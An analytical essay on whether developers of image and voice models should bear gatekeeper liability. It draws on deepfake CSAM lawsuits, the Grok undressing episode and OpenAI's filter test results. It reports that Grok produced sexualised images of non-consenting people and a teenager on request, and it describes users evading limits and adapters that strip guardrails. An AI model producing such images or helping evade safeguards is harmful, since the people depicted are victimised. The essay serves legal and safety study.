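# Gatekeeper liability for developers of image and voice models

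## What gatekeeper liability is and how it fits image and voice models

Gatekeeper liability holds a third party responsible for misconduct that it did not commit but could have prevented. Auditors can face it when their clients publish false accounts, and banks when their customers launder money. Some legal scholars and plaintiffs now want to hold companies similarly responsible for the image and voice models they build, which generate pictures or speech on request. A user can put a real person's face on a naked body, or make a recording in which a relative seems to beg for money. Such users are often hard to find and can seldom pay for the damage, so scholars and plaintiffs look to the companies whose products made it possible.

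### A lawsuit from Tennessee

In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026), they allege that a friend of one of them used a phone app to turn pictures she had sent him, and others from a yearbook and social media, into sexually explicit images and videos. They also allege that he did the same to 18 other people and traded the results online.

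The plaintiffs did not name the app, and the model behind it has been hard to identify. In March, citing law enforcement, they said it ran on xAI's model. In July they added a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. They now allege that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability AI replied that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and takes its ethical responsibilities seriously.

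Apps that undress people usually run on a modified copy of a general image generator. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), filed against the operators of some of the most popular "undressing" websites, describes this intermediate step. A developer publishes a model that anyone may copy and alter. Someone trains a copy on more images until it is very good at generating pornography. Someone else builds a paid website around the altered copy, where users upload photographs. The Tennessee plaintiffs describe much the same trade in modified versions of Stable Diffusion, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Press reports of their suit don't name a particular modified version, so the role of one in this case is inferred from how such apps usually work.

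The young man could have stopped the pictures and, if the allegations are right, so could several businesses. Stability AI could have trained its model on different images or kept the model on its own servers. A website that stored the modified version could have deleted it. The app maker could have refused photographs of real people, and a payment company could have refused to serve the app maker. None of these businesses chose the victims or asked for the images, but each supplied something the young man may have needed to make them.

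### Kraakman's definition

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct, but who might be able to prevent it. One answer, which he named "gatekeeper liability", is to hold private parties liable when they can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. A gatekeeper must therefore have something that the person committing the misconduct (the primary wrongdoer) cannot easily do without. A standard example is an auditor's approval of a company's accounts before it first sells shares to the public.

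Ordinary enforcement tries to deter the primary wrongdoer. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, draws on the economist Gary Becker's account, in which a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. A state could then save on policing by raising fines, but many offenders are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little money to pay. If a teenager has $2,000 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most $20, however large the statutory fine. Prison and more detection both raise the maximum expected penalty, but they are expensive for the state.

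A gatekeeper withholds the tool an offender needs, so it does not have to change the offender's mind. It may also detect the attempt earlier and at less expense than the police can, because the attempt passes through its business. Kraakman compared such parties to "cops on the beat".

Criminal law already holds some helpers liable, but on narrower grounds. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, a study by computer scientists, legal scholars and a Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined German law on child abuse imagery. They concluded that the user is generally the main offender, while the individual responsible for the model may be liable for assisting. That liability depends mainly on intent, which can be conditional. Gatekeeper liability does not require a shared purpose with the wrongdoer, so a company can firmly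 oppose what its users do and still be liable for failing to stop them.

A whistleblower, unlike a gatekeeper, tells the authorities and leaves them to act, and the harm may continue in the meantime. Jane Doe 4, one of the plaintiffs who joined the Tennessee suit in July, alleges that her stepfather used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one childhood photograph. US law requires companies such as xAI to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house. The plaintiffs say xAI sent one report about her, and their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says it contained only the innocent original photograph and no internet address for the user. A complete report would have helped investigators find the stepfather sooner, but blocking his requests from the start would have prevented him from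 making the images and videos with Grok.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) lists three gatekeeper roles that Kraakman distinguished: the whistleblower, the *bouncer* and the *chaperone*. A whistleblower that only reports is not a gatekeeper under the definition above, because it continues to cooperate. The other two roles fit the definition. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test, as a nightclub doorman does. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with a client, watches what the client does, and can steer the client's conduct. Lawyers and accountants are the usual chaperones, because they come to know their clients' affairs and their work requires them to know the rules.

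A bouncer needs a test it can apply quickly to strangers, and it will make crude mistakes. A chaperone can make finer judgments, but it has to monitor continually. How a developer releases its model determines which role it can play.

### Hosted models, open weights and adapters

An image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. What it learns is stored in a file of numbers, known as its parameters or *weights*, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. The user types a description, or uploads a photograph and describes a change, and the model generates a new picture.

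With a *hosted model*, the model file stays on the provider's servers. The user sends a request and gets a picture back, so every request passes through the provider. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), written for the advocacy group Control AI, lists what this allows, using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as an example. The provider can require an account, limit the number of requests, filter them, keep logs, look for patterns of abuse, change the model, and cut off one user or all users. It can act as a bouncer towards a single request and as something like a chaperone towards an account that it watches over months.

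The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model file for anyone to download. Miotti and Wasil contrast DALL-E with DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping tool that people run on their own machines. DeepFaceLab's makers cannot see how anyone uses it, exclude anyone, or change copies already distributed. The developer of an open-weight model is in the same position. It can act as a gatekeeper only at release, when it decides what goes into the file and whether to publish it, without knowing who will use it, and it has no continuing relationship with users to supervise afterward.

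This is why the change of model in the Tennessee case matters. If the app sent its requests to xAI's servers, xAI handled every photograph, but if it ran on a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI received none of them.

People who download a model can also *fine-tune* it, which means training the finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples to produce a fine-tuned derivative. Altering the whole file takes a lot of computing, so hobbyists mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and stores a small correction to them in a separate file, the *adapter*. For example, if one layer of the model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the adapter can hold two thin tables, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000. Multiplied together, they give a correction of the full size, but they contain only 16,000 numbers instead of a million,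 so the adapter is quick to make and easy to share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) used the public records of Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites that store models, to identify almost 35,000 derivatives built to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the derivatives, 96% targeted women, and the subjects ranged from world celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The download count does not measure the number of victims, and not every derivative is for pornography, though many carried signs that they were. The figures do show that adapters are common and easy to make, and a developer's built-in limits have to hold against them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in the generative-AI supply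 chain, observes that a model cannot prevent somebody from fine-tuning its guardrails away, and that there is no simple equivalent to taking down a web page.

*Voice cloning* means generating speech that sounds like a particular person. The program takes a recording of the speaker, reduces it to numbers that describe the sound of the voice, and uses them to read out any text the user types. As with images, the provider of a hosted service sees both the recording and the text, while the developer of a downloadable program sees neither.

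### The three harms

Non-consensual sexual images are the most familiar harm. A *nudification tool* turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual one. According to the San Francisco complaint, the defendants' sites received hundreds of millions of visits in a single year. One site, Drawnudes.io, told users to get consent but, the city alleges, accepted any photograph without checking.

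Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery of minors in sexually abusive situations. Generated CSAM may start from a photograph of a real child, as in Tennessee, or show a child who does not exist. The difference can matter in court. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of children. GZERO Media (2024) put the number at 13,000 and reported that he had combined the model with add-ons. A trial judge dismissed the possession charge, finding the statute unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2026, according to ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026).

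Voice fraud means impersonating someone with a cloned voice to obtain money or information. Lui and Miglionico study scams that use deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. They argue that consumer protection law has no proper liability regime for these scams, and that rules should require safeguards from both the software's developers and social media platforms.

The three harms differ in how much a gatekeeper can learn from the content alone. A gatekeeper can tell that a realistic sexual image of a small child is unlawful by looking at it. Whether a nude picture of an adult is lawful may depend on whether she agreed to it, which the picture does not show. A cloned voice asking for a bank transfer may be attempted fraud or a line from a film script. So a duty that is easy to state for the first harm requires the gatekeeper to find out about consent or purpose for the other two,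 which costs more.

### Who controls what along the supply chain

The companies and individuals between the training data and the victim form a supply chain. The developer is the organisation that trains the base model and decides how to release it. A *model host* is a website that stores and distributes models and adapters made by other people.

| Link in the chain | Example | What it controls |
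|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stability AI, xAI | The training data, the built-in limits, and whether to host the model or publish its weights |
| Fine-tuner | Anyone with a capable home computer | What the derivative is good at producing |
| Model host | Civitai, Hugging Face | Which derivatives the public can find and download |
| App maker | Sol Ecom, alleged operator of Drawnudes.io | Which photographs and requests the app accepts |
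| Payment firm | PayPal, Apple Pay | Whether the app maker can easily collect money |
| Social platform | X | Whether a finished image or recording spreads |

Some companies occupy several places. xAI both develops and runs Grok, and the plaintiffs accuse it of also licensing its technology to outside app makers. The table leaves out some suppliers, such as the cloud companies that rent out computing power and the firms whose accounts people use to sign in. According to the San Francisco complaint, users could sign in to Drawnudes.io with a Google, Discord or X account.

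Suing app makers can take nudification sites offline, but the underlying models remain available to the next operator. App makers seem the natural target because a nudification site has hardly any other purpose, and San Francisco sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney reports that ten of the most visited sites are now offline or closed to users in California, and one operator has settled. But the defendants included companies and individuals in the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China, and a site that is closed to Californians may still be open to everyone else.

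*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that developers should be liable for deepfakes because they profit from the technology and are best placed to change it. It says users are hard to identify and usually unable to pay damages, while in the United States Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The paper relies on product liability law, treating a model without basic safeguards as defectively designed, like a car without adequate brakes.

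Strictly speaking, that makes the developer a wrongdoer in its own right. The Tennessee plaintiffs agree, accusing the companies of producing CSAM as well as of negligence and defective design. This view has some merit when the image is generated on the company's own servers, but it is a stretch when a stranger has altered a downloaded model file. Either way, the practical problem is the one Kraakman described. The user decides to commit the abuse, and a court or legislature has to decide whether penalizing someone else would prevent enough of it to justify the penalty.

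Early internet law relied on companies that carried or stored other people's material, because they could block it. Twenty years ago, Zittrain predicted that once file-sharing programs began to work without a central service, pressure would shift to software developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had them. An open-weight model is the kind of software that worried him, except that its developer cannot recall it.

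### From Kraakman's conditions to an order of questions

Kraakman did not think that everyone who could prevent a wrong should have to. He set four conditions, and Zittrain reproduces their wording.

Gatekeeper liability requires "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". *Practicable* is the most important word, because a long prison sentence does not count if the police rarely find the offender.

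Kraakman requires that private incentives to act as a gatekeeper be "missing or inadequate". Huang summarises this condition almost the other way round, as a requirement that good gatekeepers already have some incentive to act. The two can be reconciled, because a party with some motive of its own is easier to supervise, but a law is needed only if that motive is too weak. Kraakman's version is more useful for image models. The plaintiffs claim that Stability AI tightened its limits in Stable Diffusion 2, lost users over it, and loosened them again. If that is true, the company had a commercial incentive to loosen its limits, which is a reason for liability on Kraakman's wording but would count against choosing the developer as a gatekeeper at all on Huang's.

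The gatekeeper must be one that can and will reliably prevent the misconduct, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". This depends on *gatekeeper capacity*, which is how reliably and cheaply the company can detect and block misuse, and on *displacement*, which is the movement of misconduct to another supplier, method or place. If a developer blocks 100 attempts to make fakes and 60 of those users get what they wanted from a rival, the *leakage rate* is 60% and the developer has prevented 40 fakes. Of the conditions for gatekeeper liability, this is the one that open-weight models make hardest to meet.

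Last, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct "at reasonable cost". Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. A company that fears liability may block lawful work. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani expected this *over-deterrence* if online gatekeepers faced strict liability (liability regardless of care).

A more basic objection is that gatekeeper liability punishes the wrong party. *Beware of the Watchdog*, a philosophical paper about auditors, corporate lawyers and securities analysts, argues that it can be unfair and can also fail to be justified by its consequences. The unfairness seems clearer for a researcher who publishes a model for free than for a company that sells nude images by the credit. Kraakman's conditions partly answer the objection because they make the third party liable only where action against the wrongdoer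 has failed, but they don't specify how much a developer should pay for someone else's decision.

These conditions suggest an order of inquiry. The first question is whether penalties on users and market pressure on developers already prevent enough harm, because if they do, there is no case for a new liability. The second is what a developer can stop, both when it runs the model itself and after it has released the weights. The third is the leakage rate, because a company that can block misuse may still achieve little if the users go elsewhere. The record of earlier gatekeeper rules belongs at this stage too, since there has been time to observe displacement under them. Only after these steps can the harm prevented be weighed against the lawful use lost. If the balance favours liability, a legislator or judge still has to choose which company in the chain should bear it and by what standard: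 strict liability, negligence (liability only for a lack of reasonable care), or a duty with a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from liability if it has taken specified steps. The answers can differ between a hosted image service, a downloadable model, an adapter and a voice-cloning product.

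## Whether penalties on users and market pressure on developers are enough

Kraakman's first two conditions allow gatekeeper liability only where penalties on wrongdoers and market incentives for gatekeepers both fall short. If police and victims can deter the people who make abusive images and recordings, or if developers already block the abuse for commercial reasons, making developers liable adds cost and prevents little further abuse.

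### Why few users pay for what they do

In October 2023 a New Jersey teenager learned that a classmate had put her Instagram photographs through Clothoff, a nudification website, and sent the results to others on Snapchat. Unlike most victims, she knew who had done it. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) reports that prosecutors still brought no charges. The police could not use what school officials had gathered, and the classmate and the witnesses refused to hand over their devices. She sued the classmate for $150,000 per image. In October 2025 she also sued the website's alleged operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands. She says people in Belarus run the company under false names.

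Penalties on users are often hard to enforce. Users hide behind throwaway accounts and VPNs, which conceal their internet address, and once other people copy an image, it is nearly impossible to find out who posted it first. The user, the website's operator, its server and the victim may be in four different countries, so even a court that wants to help may have no power over the user or the operator.

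Many offenders are also children. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Louk cites, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school in the past year. This figure doesn't measure the number of offenders, since a whole school may hear of one image, but the maker is quite likely to be another pupil. A pupil can't pay $150,000, and courts are reluctant to jail children. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues add that policing so many users would be extremely difficult to administer even if all of them were adults who could pay.

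### What the TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE Acts add

The main federal law against these images is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or generated. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty and can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

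A two-year prison sentence may deter little if offenders rarely serve it. If only one offender in a thousand served it in full and the rest served no time, the average punishment would be about 17.5 hours per offender.

The Act also has gaps. It criminalizes publication, so someone who makes the images and keeps them to himself does not violate it. It probably doesn't cover pictures of women in bikinis either, which made up much of the output in the Grok episode described below. Removal also comes late. In January 2024, generated images of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views in 17 hours, and a platform could have allowed all those views and still met a 48-hour deadline. An ordinary victim may take much longer than that to find out that an image exists.

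The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and sent to the House, would give people depicted in sexual deepfakes a federal claim against those who make or share them. But the New Jersey teenager had already found a federal claim to bring. She lacked evidence the police could use and a defendant with money, and a new right to sue would not provide either.

Neither Act covers voice fraud, which was illegal long before voice cloning existed. The offender in these cases is more likely to be an adult working for profit, possibly abroad. Recovering the money depends largely on speed, because a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer before the thief moves the funds elsewhere. But a victim who believes she has just rescued her grandson has no reason to call the bank. Even if the bank freezes the transfer, the caller loses only that payment and can try someone else.

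### The case for giving enforcement more time

Direct enforcement may have barely started rather than failed. Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, thinks there are plenty of laws but enforcement is missing. All fifty states have laws against non-consensual intimate images, and at least forty-five have extended them to deepfakes, mostly within the past several years. California gave its public prosecutors express powers against nudification sites only in 2025.

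His own office's lawsuit against undressing sites is the best evidence for this view. Most of its sixteen targets are no longer accessible, and Louk counts two settlements so far. One city's lawyers achieved this with an ordinary unfair-competition statute.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that adding new provisions is better than enforcing the existing ones vigorously. The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, while the European Commission's investigation of X, the social network that xAI owns, remained unresolved after ten months. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and was also still open in mid-October.

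More money and patience would help against website operators, because there are relatively few of them. Louk cites a 2025 analysis of 85 nudification sites, a number that a few well-staffed offices could work through, although new sites are cheap to set up. Users are far more numerous. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made on X over eight days, and they came from about 8,500 different people. No prosecutor could afford to bring thousands of small cases a week. The argument that enforcement is still new and underfunded is therefore a good reply to people who think nudification sites are beyond the law, but it does not show that practicable penalties could deter the sites' customers.

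### When a developer has its own reasons to block abuse

The victim of a fake image is usually not the developer's customer, so her injury doesn't directly cost the developer money. A developer will still block abuse voluntarily if it expects the abuse to cost it more than blocking would. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year to run and drives away users worth another $4 million a year. A company that cares only about money will install the filter if it expects to lose more than $5 million a year in other business without it.

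Corporate customers are probably the strongest source of market pressure on developers. A bank or a publisher that builds an image generator into its own product does not want to explain to its clients why the same generator makes fake nude images of schoolgirls, and it can switch supplier. Reputation with the general public is a less reliable source of pressure, since some of the public wants fewer limits. App stores can remove a service's app from phones, but they can't control a model file that people download to their own computers. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover, but they will do so only if they expect claims. Without some prospect of liability they have little to insure, so insurance can strengthen a liability rule but can't easily replace one.

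Developers have less commercial reason to block sexual content if it attracts users, as xAI seems to have believed. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company embraced sexualised material to gain popularity and ignored internal warnings. Staff who prepared its training data had to sign a waiver accepting that they would see such material. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

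### The Grok episode

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content with Grok. Separately, anyone could reply to somebody else's photograph on X and ask Grok's account to alter it, and the altered picture appeared publicly under the original post. Through December, users increasingly asked the account to undress people.

On 31 December Musk posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the *New York Times*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. AI Forensics, the European research organisation that published Bouchaud's report, and the Center for Countering Digital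 Hate, a campaign group, each sampled the images. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

| Who counted | Sample | How they classified it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | A Google vision model, with a manual check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
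| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | One model to find women and another to find sexual content, with manual review of a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images, 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted, counting sexual positions, underwear, swimwear and suggestive fluids | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

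The estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions. The *Times* looked only for women and chose a conservative threshold, while the campaign group included men and children and counted swimwear. Other early figures are further apart. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The *Times* estimate is equivalent to nearly 140 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only the stream of images it had observed and called its own figure conservative. At the high end, the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.

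None of these counts measured consent directly, and some people will have asked for bikini pictures of themselves. Bouchaud's data suggest that these people were a minority, because 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok were to somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, including plain questions, so it is only indirect evidence about the pictures.

The figure for children needs the most care. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled that up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the count doesn't support that, because the group's definition of a sexualised image included ordinary swimwear and many legal definitions do not. Some of the pictures were plainly worse than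 that. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls and very young women in minimal attire, and Grok also produced a sexually explicit image of a teenager at a user's request.

Even the lowest scaled-up estimate is far higher than the number hosted on specialist sites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### What xAI restricted, and whether output fell

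The company first tried warning its users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This was an unusually favourable test of user penalties, because the requests were public and came from identifiable accounts. Users kept making large amounts of such content, and five days after the warning X began restricting the tool.

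Starting on 8–9 January, only paying subscribers could generate images through Grok's account on X. The separate Grok app stayed free (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

Public output did fall sharply. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images on X at the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Before the paywall, subscribers had made 22% of the images. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, for every 50 images of people in minimal attire before the restrictions there were about two afterwards. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the company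 could cut the abuse drastically within a week once it wanted to.

It did much less about what happened in private. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On 20 January users could still make sexualised images of real people. Nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for humiliating or sexual versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. According to the Reuters story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. In one case the reporter told Grok that the man in the picture had been abused as a child.

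Later checks found that the problem had shrunk but not gone away. NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire* reports that in April NBC News found dozens of new images on X from the previous month, made by users who had learned to get around the limits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women among the public creations on Grok's own site, and that xAI removed the ones it was shown.

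### Did the market do it?

The scandal may have helped Grok and X commercially. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% worldwide in the first three weeks of January compared with the same period in December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in heise online's *Media report*. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January, though he did not mention the images, and other news may have brought people to the site. This evidence doesn't prove that the abuse was profitable over a year, but it makes it hard to believe that users were leaving in disgust.

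Apple applied the clearest market pressure. It later told senators that it had rejected an update of the Grok app in January and warned that it might remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that the update passed only on its second submission. The threat produced changes, but, as MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) points out, Apple made it in private and never carried it out. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasted the stores' inaction over Grok with how quickly they had removed other apps. A store gives up much less by removing an obscure undressing app than by removing one of its ten most popular apps.

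Governments were acting at the same time. France opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by the 12th, and California's attorney general began an inquiry on the 14th. Timing alone can't separate their effect from Apple's. But when X announced the new limits, it said it would block pictures of real people in bikinis and underwear in countries "where such content is illegal". X seems to have been responding to law, since a company worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to draw the line at national borders.

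Its rivals behaved differently without any such crisis. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one, usually with a warning about consent. The test was small and the requests were blunt, so it provides little evidence of how these services would have handled a user trying to trick them. But it shows that refusing the obvious request was technically easy in January 2026 and that three large companies had already chosen to do it.

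### Where the two conditions are met

Sexual images of adults and teenagers meet the first condition, because the harm is serious and the people who cause it are too numerous, too hard to trace and often too young for practicable penalties to deter. Child sexual abuse material is a closer case. Producing it carries a minimum federal sentence of fifteen years, police give it priority, and American companies must report it, so a user of a hosted service runs a real risk of being caught. But a user who runs a downloaded model at home sends no requests to a provider that could report him. Voice fraud probably meets the condition too, though that conclusion rests more on how the crime works than on measured results.

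Whether the second condition is met depends more on the developer than on the type of harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had enough reason of their own to refuse direct requests to undress people. Liability would add little for them, except to discourage them from changing their minds and to push them to deal with more determined users. xAI had the same technical options but much weaker incentives, which were inadequate on almost any reading of the record. Private incentives are also inadequate for hosted services that advertise fewer limits and for nudification sites, whose entire income comes from the abuse.

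The effect of market pressure is harder to judge for developers of open-weight models. A large company that publishes weights still has a brand to protect. But people who download a free model have no subscription to cancel, the download needs no app store's approval, and the developer of the base model may never be blamed for abuse produced with someone else's adapter. Llama's refusals don't settle the matter, because the reporters tested it as a chatbot and not in an altered version. On balance, the market gives these developers some reason to be careful about what they release but very little reason to care what happens to it afterwards.

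Market pressure on voice-cloning companies also depends on who their customers are. A company that sells to film studios and audiobook publishers has customers who would object to a fraud scandal. But a company that offers cheap cloning to anonymous users may never learn which of its recordings were used to steal money, and the victims will seldom know which company to blame.

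## What a developer can stop when it runs the model itself

A company that runs its own model handles every request, so it can step in when someone opens an account, when a prompt or photograph arrives, when the model responds, and after the user has the result. Current software recognises sexual content well and children fairly well, but it is much worse at judging whether someone has consented or whether a user intends fraud.

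### Accounts and payment

An account check ties a request to an email address, a payment card or an identity document, so that the company can recognise the same person later and give investigators a lead. It doesn't help the company assess the request itself. An email address is a weak identifier because anyone can get another one for free. A card is stronger because a bank has usually checked who holds it, although some criminals pay with stolen cards.

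Companies can also use accounts to limit what some people may do. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora, it admitted only adults and restricted uploads of faces, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks and safety tests.)

### Prompts and uploaded photographs

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. It misses sexual requests phrased in innocent language and blocks art historians writing about nudes. Newer filters use a *classifier*, a model that sorts material into categories, or a language model that compares the request with a written policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a system that also examines the prompt and the uploaded photograph together. This matters for editing because "take off the coat" is harmless when the photograph shows a shop dummy but may not be when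 it shows a person.

A developer can check uploads separately for known CSAM. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how the company does this for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. Software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, reduces each upload to a short fingerprint, or *hash*, and compares it with the hashes of catalogued abuse images. A confirmed match is strong evidence, so OpenAI rejects the upload, bans the account and sends a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

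Matching can't find an image that nobody has catalogued, such as the innocent childhood photograph that Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly used. For new material, OpenAI relies on classifiers, including one that sorts uploads into realistic adults, realistic children and pictures with no realistic person in them. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the 1,113 children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. It recognised only 78% of the adults as adults.

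OpenAI set the classifier to treat people of uncertain age as children. At launch the company allowed no edits to realistic photographs of children, so a typical mistake stopped a young-looking adult from editing a picture of herself.

### Refusals and checks on the finished picture

In OpenAI's 2025 system, the chat model that passes requests to the image generator can refuse a request before the prompt filters check it. After the generator makes a picture, another model can inspect the picture before the user sees it. This last check doesn't require predicting from the prompt what the picture will show.

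In OpenAI's 2025 tests, letting the chat model refuse requests made the system a little safer but blocked many more acceptable requests. The company used thousands of conversations that outside testers had written to get around its rules. With only the prompt and output filters, the system produced forbidden pictures 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden pictures fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

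On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the rate of wrongful refusals was only 0.7%, but 6.8% of the results broke the rules. Ordinary users probably make fewer borderline requests than professional testers, so the filters have fewer chances to refuse a harmless request that looks bad.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how much each check contributes. The company generated pictures from prompts it had designed to break its rules, and an automated grader identified the violations. It ran this test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws.

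| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Share of those that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the picture check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures that got past both | 27 | 58 |
| Those pictures as a share of all generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

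Using both checks is worthwhile because they mostly fail on different pictures. In standard mode, 27 of the 685 violations got past both checks, compared with about 20 if their mistakes had been unrelated.

The thinking mode catches a smaller share of forbidden pictures, but it also produces fewer of them because it turns many abusive requests into harmless pictures. Under a rule requiring every system to catch 95% of forbidden pictures, the standard mode would pass and the thinking mode would fail, although a user is about as likely to get such a picture from either. A legal standard should therefore probably measure how often forbidden pictures reach users.

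In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, one of two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), 1.09% of hostile prompts led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. For sexual content the figure was 0.52%, compared with 2.07% for the previous model. Those percentages fit a sample of about 193 prompts, in which one picture got through instead of four. OpenAI reports that none of the changes in this measure was statistically significant.

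The highest miss rate, 2.86%, was for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, a category in which the purpose of a picture often matters more than its content. For this model, OpenAI reported how much abuse the system let through in tests but not how often it wrongly refused lawful requests.

### Logs, watermarks and closed accounts

A user who fails once can try again. If each attempt at an abusive picture has a 0.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that keeps no record of refusals is therefore much weaker against a persistent user than against someone who tries once.

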